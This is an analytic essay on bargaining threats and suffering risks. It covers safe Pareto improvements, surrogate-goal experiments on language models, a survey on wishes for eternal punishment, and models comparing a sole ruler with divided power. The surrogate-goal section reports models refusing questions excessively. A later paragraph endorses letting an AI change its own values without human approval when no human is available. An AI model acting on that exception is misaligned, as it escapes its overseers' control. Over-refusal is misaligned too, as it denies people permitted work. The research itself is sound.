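A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. When powers bargain, it is often hard to tell whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement, because each may expect to win without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that are safe, meaning that nobody needs to predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone to know they are improvements.

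In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament sends a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it and can raise an army or not. A country with an army can invade one without an army, so both representatives will arm. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their representatives' judgement but have no idea what the representatives will do.

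The parliaments can agree to ban armies and to have their representatives treat a clash of unarmed demands as they would a war. For example, they might tie the representatives' pay to the outcome, with the same heavy penalty for a clash as for a war. The payoffs below are invented, and Aliceland's comes first in each pair.

| Aliceland | Bobbesia | Result with armies | Result by which the unarmed representatives are paid | What the countries really get without armies |
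|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Demands | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| Demands | Yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Yields | Demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Yields | Yields | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. Each country gains 0.55 on average if the representatives would have clashed in one dispute in 20, and loses nothing if they would never have clashed.

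This reasoning assumes that the representatives ignore options that are always worse than another and play equivalent games in equivalent ways. The parliaments must also make their instructions conditional on each other's, because a country that gave up its army alone would invite invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe unilateral versions, in which only one side changes its representative's instructions.

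In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) extend such agreements to more situations. The players write their choices on paper, and binding rules turn each pair of choices into real actions and payments. In the paper's version of Chicken, the drivers lose 9 each if both dare. Under the new rules, every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so drivers who both choose to dare lose only 2 each. The players produce that result with a lottery between both daring and both swerving.

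With these payoffs, the lottery has to pick the real crash 5 times in 12. The drivers are better off, but if the crash stood for an executed threat, the League would still carry out the threat after 5 in 12 clashes. A safe Pareto improvement guarantees only that the players do no worse by their own values.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the result. They prove that an improvement then exists under very mild assumptions, essentially whenever one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In their tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players produced substantially more frequent and larger improvements than earlier methods did.

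### When self-interested powers would agree

An arrangement that is better for everyone can still fail if each side fears that being willing to accept it will look like weakness. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite because it expects the other to yield.

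DiGiovanni and his co-authors add a renegotiation step to such programs. Each program works out what would happen if both acted as originally planned. If the plans clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to their plans. A player who is sure that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate can't expect to lose by adding this step, because the step changes the outcome only when both sides benefit.

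The players might still propose different improvements and end up with the same bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on the other player's program. Under similar assumptions, each player then gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without another losing. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each employer.

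This guarantee is what a player would have got by giving way completely. In the dispute over the star systems, the powers might respond to a clash by leaving the systems empty. The Union would be no worse off than if it had withdrawn, the League would be no better off than if it had dropped its demand, and nobody would run the simulations. The League would have little reason to bargain harder in the hope of reaching this outcome.

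The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several weaknesses in these results. The results assume that the players commit simultaneously and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation may also be wrong if a power judges others by crude signs, such as whether they use these methods at all. The published program offers its fallback unconditionally, so an aggressive opponent risks little by pushing harder. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

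### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give AI models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement and threatens to spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model has to give in or refuse, and the researchers wanted it to give in to both threats equally often.

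They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and then respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model making the decision saw only an ordinary threat.
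- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. For each scenario they collected 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, to see whether the new goal would distort other decisions.

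| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in decisions about burning money without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5 percentage points |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

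Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores considerably, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 also refused some requests under the three-step procedure, and it produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

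Some models at first refused to give in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers changed the instructions to prevent both and produce the behaviour they wanted to copy.

The experiments test only how the target responds. No threatener chose between the two kinds of threat, so the experiments don't show that a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models also had only two possible answers, whereas a real target could run an advertising campaign to counter false rumours. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and his co-authors suggest that later tests should measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

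### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky doubted that an agent would keep a surrogate goal. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has as much reason to guard against threats about spheres as she once had to guard against threats to her life, so she might add another surrogate or delete her concern about spheres. Baumann replies that she could make herself care about keeping her new goals. He adds that an agent that chooses a policy for all situations in advance would not need to change its goals. It could treat threats about spheres as serious because that is the best policy by its original values.

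A more practical worry is that people take greater risks when they have less to lose. Once the League threatens only to waste computing time, the Union's government would want its negotiator to refuse every demand. If the League expects this interference, it has reason to threaten simulated minds again. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful.

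The proposed remedy is to leave the bargaining to an agent that really has the surrogate goal, and to install that goal before making any other decision about bargaining. The negotiator would then fear a breakdown in talks as much as the government once did. This is easiest to arrange for an isolated dispute. The Center quotes Oesterheld, who accepts that it would be a problem if he spent 20 years making decisions differently because he knew that an AI with surrogate goals would eventually manage his resources.

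Researchers have not settled how strictly an agent must ignore the protection it expects. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the rival would stay out. Joining therefore does not worsen the rival's position, but the prospect of an agreement has made the agent more aggressive, which could cause a conflict if the rival stays out.

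Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the theory. Even if a surrogate goal improves on how an agent would otherwise bargain, a very different policy, such as refusing every threat, might be better still. The Center thinks methods like the renegotiating programs might close this gap, because they can improve on any policy the players bring to them.

The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt such useful methods without help, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed every human, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center thinks an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available would avoid this at little risk.

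### What the threatener must accept

The Union can adopt some of these measures alone or with friendly powers, while others require the League to take part.

| Measure | Needs the League's agreement? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing every threat | No | The League must learn of the policy before it commits |
| Collective punishment | No | Enough other powers must be willing to bear the cost |
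| Common law | Yes, unless others can impose it | A court that the League can't ignore |
| Surrogate goal | No | The League must believe in it and find the surrogate threat at least as attractive |
| Joint safe Pareto improvement | Yes | Both powers must be able to bind themselves |
| Renegotiating programs | Yes | Each power must be able to verify the other's program |

An indifferent League has good reason to cooperate with the last three measures, since it wants star systems and gains nothing from pain. A fanatical League that thought the Union deserved to suffer would be much harder to deflect. It would want to torment minds that the Union cared about, and might prefer the real threat even if wasting computer time took fewer resources. Refusal would not stop it from hurting those minds either, so the Union would have to rely on punishment, or on defences that could reach the League's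 machines.

Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying measures that threateners dislike, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. But if the League expected the Union to adopt a surrogate goal and then refuse all threats, it would have little reason to threaten the surrogate. So the Union may have to choose between deflecting threats, which means still giving in to some of them, and trying to end them, which puts the victims at risk if the League has already committed to carrying them out.

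## Weighing the threats against the cruelty that divided power prevents

Surrogate goals, collective punishment and the other ways of defusing threats might greatly reduce the suffering that rival powers cause by carrying out threats. Any suffering that remains is a drawback of keeping power divided, but divided power also prevents one cruel or fanatical ruler from using every computer and star system to make others suffer.

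Rulers also use terror to control their subjects, but that terror could fade once everybody obeyed. A ruler who enjoys others' pain, or thinks they deserve it, would not have that reason to stop.

### How many people want eternal punishment

Many people think that wrongdoers ought to suffer even when it deters nobody. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors worry that a fanatic with advanced AI could act on this belief by making a large part of humanity suffer, possibly forever. To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

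The researchers analysed the answers of only 1,084 people, all of whom had passed two attention checks, given a valid age and said they had answered honestly. These people also had not badly contradicted themselves about what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain.

For each of three statements, the table shows how many respondents agreed with it and also gave matching answers to two separate questions. These respondents chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

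| Statement | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell does not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These wishes are not confined to believers in hell, since China's population is mostly atheist or agnostic. Across all six countries, more than half of the respondents said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 per cent or more.

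Althaus and his co-authors urge caution about these results. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and some may have read the statement about hell as a request to say how much they dislike evil. The samples came from online panels and did not represent whole countries. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever" and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample had passed the initial checks, so the country's relatively low figure may reflect careless answers more than mild views. A stricter selection of 748 respondents from all six countries gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

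Agreeing with a survey statement commits nobody to anything, and some people who agree would surely recoil from actually building a hell, so the answers don't show that between a tenth and a quarter of possible rulers would build one. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a powerful AI might make ordering one as easy as answering a survey.

The survey also provides little evidence about the scale of the suffering. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people today. Tormenting that many people forever would be a vast atrocity, but a ruler of many star systems could do it with a tiny fraction of their resources. To spend all those resources on torment, the ruler would have to keep finding new victims. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how this might happen in a "purity spiral", where members of a movement compete to propose harsher punishments and keep widening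 the definition of an enemy. The paper calls such dynamics far-fetched, so a ruler who wants revenge on particular people seems much more likely than one who wants to fill the universe with pain.

### Whether sole rulers would be worse than average

A struggle for control of the world might favour cruel people. Althaus and his co-authors note that the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always shown strong signs of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Most fanatics who came to power did so through violent coups or revolutions, where certainty and a lack of scruples are useful. In the survey, the wish to create hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, but they suggest that if sadists and fanatics won such a struggle, they would be more likely than other rulers to want extreme punishment.

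Someone who gained power through control of advanced AI might need technical foresight more than a talent for purges. Althaus and his co-authors accept that AI could allow coups with little bloodshed, which would make more kinds of people willing to attempt one. They conclude that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup.

Even if sole rulers were worse than the average person, they might not be much worse than the rulers of separate powers. Stalin, Mao and Hitler ruled in a divided world, after winning struggles inside their own countries or movements. A sole ruler would have won one more contest, and only the extra selection for cruelty in that contest counts against a singleton. A democratic world government formed by consent might select less for cruelty than the present system of states does.

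*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* very roughly estimates that 6 to 12 per cent of the world's people are ideological fanatics. But it finds only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), and they produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. If a random person gained control of the world, the chance of getting a fanatic would be around one in ten. If a country gained control, with odds proportional to its economic output, the chance of a fanatical regime would be nearer one in 200. Many fanatics would also stop far short of devoting everything to cruelty.

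Even with unlimited time and superintelligent advisers, a ruler might not grow wiser. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a world under one person would have quite a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible, though MacAskill is surprised by how many people think it would. One reason for their doubt is that people may avoid any reflection that threatens their ideology or interests. Fanatics seem especially likely to do this. A ruler who believes that a holy text cannot be wrong is unlikely to ask an AI to look for mistakes in it.

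### A comparison with numbers

Suppose that devoting all the world's resources to cruelty would cause 100 units of suffering. If a sole ruler has a 1 per cent chance of doing this, the expected suffering is 1 unit. If ten rulers each control a tenth of the resources, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of devoting their share to cruelty, the expected suffering is still 1 unit, because each ruler can cause at most 10 units.

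Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that executed threats absorb 20 per cent of the world's resources. If each unit of those resources causes as much suffering as it would under a cruel ruler, threats add 1 to the divided world's average, doubling it to 2.

If the struggle for supremacy favours cruel people, so that 3 per cent of sole rulers are cruel, the average suffering under a single ruler rises to 3. The divided world then has less suffering on average unless the chance of such threats exceeds 10 per cent.

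| Chance that a sole ruler is cruel | Chance of large executed threats | Average under one ruler | Average under ten powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 3% | 10% | 3 | 3 |

More generally, dividing power lowers average suffering when

*s* − *r* > *t* × *f* × *k*

Here *s* is the chance that a sole ruler is cruel, and *r* is the chance that the ruler of one of several powers is cruel. *t* is the probability that large threats are carried out, and *f* is the fraction of the world's resources used to carry them out. *k* is the suffering they cause per unit of resources, relative to what a cruel ruler would cause.

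The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. If threats absorbed only 1 per cent of resources, a 5 per cent chance of them would add 0.05 to the average. Even if such threats were certain, they would add only 1.

The formula also leaves out how powers restrain one another. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* discusses six of the most fanatical regimes in history. Foreign armies overthrew two of them, Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the regimes in North Korea and Iran survive. Six regimes are too few to establish a rate, and the invaders did not act chiefly to rescue the victims. But if outside powers prevented a third of the suffering from cruel rulers, the divided world's average suffering without threats would fall from 1 to about 0.67. Even if sole rulers were no worse than others, dividing power would then lower average suffering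 as long as the chance of large threats being carried out was below about 1.7 per cent. Strong defences would remove much of this benefit.

### Averages and extremes

Two worlds with the same average can have very different risks of disaster. The table uses the original assumptions, with a 1 per cent chance that any ruler is cruel and a 5 per cent chance that large threats are carried out.

| | One ruler | Ten powers without threats | Ten powers with threats |
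|---|---|---|---|
| Average suffering | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of any large-scale cruelty or executed threats | 1% | 9.6% | 14% |
| Chance that suffering reaches 50 or more | 1% | about 1 in 41 million | about 1 in 175,000 |
| Share of average suffering that comes from the worst 1% of outcomes | 100% | 14% | 13% |

Dividing power nearly eliminates the worst outcomes, and executed threats then double the average without restoring them, because 20 is far below 100.

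On these figures, someone who cares only about the average would prefer the single ruler. But *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* discusses arguments that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies. If we double the weight of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, the single ruler's score rises from 1 to 2, while the score of the ten powers with threats rises from 2 to about 2.2. If we triple it, the scores are 3 and about 2.5, so a moderate aversion to risk is enough to make the divided world preferable.

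Researchers disagree about how much expected suffering comes from extreme outcomes. Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) suggests modelling future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful agents cooperate and what they value. Multiplying such factors gives a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes involve modest suffering and a few involve enormous amounts. The share that comes from the worst outcomes rises with σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of suffering. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for 9 per cent of expected suffering if σ is 1, 37 per cent if it is 2, and 75 per cent if it is 3.

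Baumann doesn't know the right value of σ. Deaths in war follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which supports paying attention to the worst cases, but the evidence on other kinds of harm is more mixed. He considers it very unlikely that anyone will carry out large-scale threats. He recommends spending a significant part of effort on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

Even if the worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for most expected suffering, threats may account for only part of that suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* compares sources of suffering to words in a large sample of American English. Only 0.27 per cent of the distinct words make up half of the text, but that is still 135 words. The worst futures might likewise have many causes, including some that nobody has thought of. So we can't choose between one power and several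 by imagining the most frightening thing that could happen under each.

### Whether threats could bring the extremes back

Threats could make a divided world as bad as one under a cruel sole ruler if they took up a very large share of the world's resources. This is hard to imagine with ten equal powers, because each power making threats controls only a tenth of those resources. Carrying out one threat could therefore cause at most as much suffering as one cruel ruler among the ten, unless it caused more suffering per unit of resources.

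To reach 50, five powers would have to devote everything they owned to carrying out threats. Indifferent powers would not choose this, though several might do so by accident if they raced to commit themselves and left no way to back down. Fanatics would be more willing, but a world with five fanatical powers would be in terrible danger even if nobody made a threat. A world of two equal powers is more exposed, because either could reach 50 alone.

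The other possibility is that executed threats cause more suffering per unit of resources than ordinary cruelty does. If they caused five times as much, threats that absorbed 20 per cent of resources would cause as much suffering as ordinary cruelty that absorbed all of them. If they caused 100 times as much, 1 per cent would be enough.

A threatener might create suffering far more efficiently than a vengeful ruler would, because it wants as much leverage as possible from what it uses. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources than threatening to destroy something good. The League would therefore look for the way that uses the fewest resources to create what the Union finds most horrible. A vengeful ruler might instead want to punish particular people in their own bodies,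 with guards and an audience, even though the same resources could run thousands of simulated minds.

But leverage depends on what the target believes and cares about. If the Union doubts that simple programs can feel, the League may have to build detailed, humanlike minds, which would take more computing power than the simplest mind capable of suffering. If the Union is more horrified by insults to its religion than by pain, carrying out the threat might cause no suffering. And a cruel ruler with a superintelligent assistant could ask for the most efficient form of torment just as easily as a threatener could. So *k* could be above or below 1, and a value of 100 would need special circumstances.

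Some ethical views make those circumstances easier to find. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a view on which the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. If the worst pain is intense enough, a single instance of it could be worse than any amount of mild pain that could physically exist. On this view, if threateners created such pain and cruel rulers did not, carrying out a small threat could be worse than milder cruelty across an empire. However, the survey respondents who wanted eternal punishment endorsed "unbearable pain", so there is little reason to think that only threateners would create it.

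The model also assumed that the ten rulers' characters are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1 per cent chance of some shared cause that makes all ten cruel, such as a spreading ideology or a flaw in an AI system that they all use. If each ruler's overall chance of being cruel stays at 1 per cent, average suffering is still 1. But dividing power now cuts the chance of cruelty everywhere from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, rather than to practically zero. Shared causes are a realistic concern, since communist governments at their peak ruled more than a third of humanity.

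### What if good things count too?

So far the comparison has counted only suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much executed threats would reduce the value of a future that also contains good things. They score extinction at 0 and roughly the best future humanity could achieve at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

*Better Futures* supposes in a footnote that executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, one because those resources no longer produce anything good and another because they produce something bad. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future has negative value, since the 1 unit of bad counts as 100 and outweighs the 99 units of good.

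The same arithmetic gives the share of resources at which threats would cancel out everything good. The middle column assumes that powers use all their remaining resources in the best possible way. The last column assumes that those resources produce only a tenth as much value.

| How much more bad things weigh than good | Share of resources that cancels the best future | Share that cancels a future a tenth as good |
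|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 9% |
| 10 times | 9% | 1% |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.1% |

The last column may be more accurate. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average have 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. He says his optimism about the future leaves s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat".

On some views, value has an upper limit, so beyond a certain point more good things add almost nothing. A future's value then depends on whether we subtract the bad things before or after applying the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 unit and a future contains 99 good units and 1 bad unit. If we subtract first, 98 good units remain and the future still has the maximum value. If we first limit the good and the bad separately to 1 unit each, they cancel and the total is zero.

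Moorhouse and MacAskill work through several such views, assuming that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| View of value | Their verdict on the future |
|---|---|
| Upper limit; bad things subtracted first and not given much extra weight | Probably mostly great |
| Upper limit; bad things subtracted first but given heavy weight | Unlikely to be mostly great |
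| Upper limit; good and bad limited separately, with limits of similar size | Worth zero at most |
| Upper limit on good; no limit, or a much larger one, on bad | Probably worse than nothing |
| No upper limit; bad things not given heavy weight | Uncertain |
| No upper limit; bad things given heavy weight | Unlikely to be mostly great |

Most of these views are sensitive to threats, so Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires sacrifices. But the essay, which does not recommend a single ruler, lists concentrated power as another obstacle to a good future, because a small group of rulers is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

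Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on a natural way of modelling views that limit good and bad separately, a future would fail to be mostly great if just one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad things. Whether there is any significant cruelty then matters much more than how far it extends. In the model above, the chance of some large-scale cruelty is 1 per cent under one ruler and 9.6 per cent under ten, even before anyone makes a threat, so such a view would count against dividing power. But a careless sole ruler could easily cross so low a threshold by accident, so nearly every future may fail to be mostly great on such a view.

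Giving bad things more weight strengthens the case for whichever arrangement leads to less suffering, because the extra weight applies to suffering from both cruelty and threats. Dividing power reduces suffering if sole rulers are cruel 3 per cent of the time and threats are as likely as in the original example, but it adds suffering if sole rulers are no worse than others.

The weight given to bad things relative to good ones can change the answer only when dividing power increases both or reduces both. For example, if dividing power adds 5 units of good through trade but also 1 unit of suffering, it is worthwhile only if a unit of suffering counts less than five times as much as a unit of good.

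### The case for each answer

People who think the threats outweigh the gain can point out that the motives behind them are ordinary. A sole ruler would fill the world with suffering on purpose only if he wanted suffering or was willing to use it on a vast scale, whereas threats require only one power that is indifferent to suffering and another that cares about it. If strong defences prevent powers from restraining one another, and sole rulers are no crueller than other rulers, dividing power only adds the suffering from threats. This argument is strongest when the alternative is a well-designed democratic world government, whose leaders might be less likely to be cruel than the rulers of ten separate powers.

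The opposing argument is that a cruel ruler gets what he wants by causing suffering, whereas a threatener who is indifferent to suffering loses by carrying out the threat and would prefer to settle. Powers may also find ways to defuse threats, but no outside power could help the victims of a cruel singleton.

History gives this case some support. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Those ten account for 68 per cent of the deaths in the 116 deadliest events. Geopolitical competition was the main cause of another of the ten, the First World War. But all ten took place in a divided world, so they are much better evidence of how dangerous fanatics can be than of whether a single government would have made fanatics more or less likely to gain power.

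Another reasonable view is that nobody can tell which effect is larger. Suppose the chance of large executed threats is between 0.1 and 20 per cent, that they use between 0.1 and 20 per cent of resources, and that they cause between a tenth and ten times as much suffering per unit of resources as cruelty does. Average suffering from threats could then be from 0.00001 to 40 on the scale of 100. These ranges are guesses, but existing evidence does little to narrow them. The benefit of dividing power is also uncertain, and could even be negative if a single government would choose its leaders well.

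This last answer is the most convincing for average suffering. The evidence is a little better for the extremes, because a single ruler only has to be cruel enough to produce an outcome near 100, while divided power would require something unusual, such as a cause that corrupts every ruler at once, or threats that absorb most of the world's resources or cause far more suffering per unit of resources than cruelty does. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the very worst futures therefore has some reason to prefer divided power, even if threats make it the worse choice on average.
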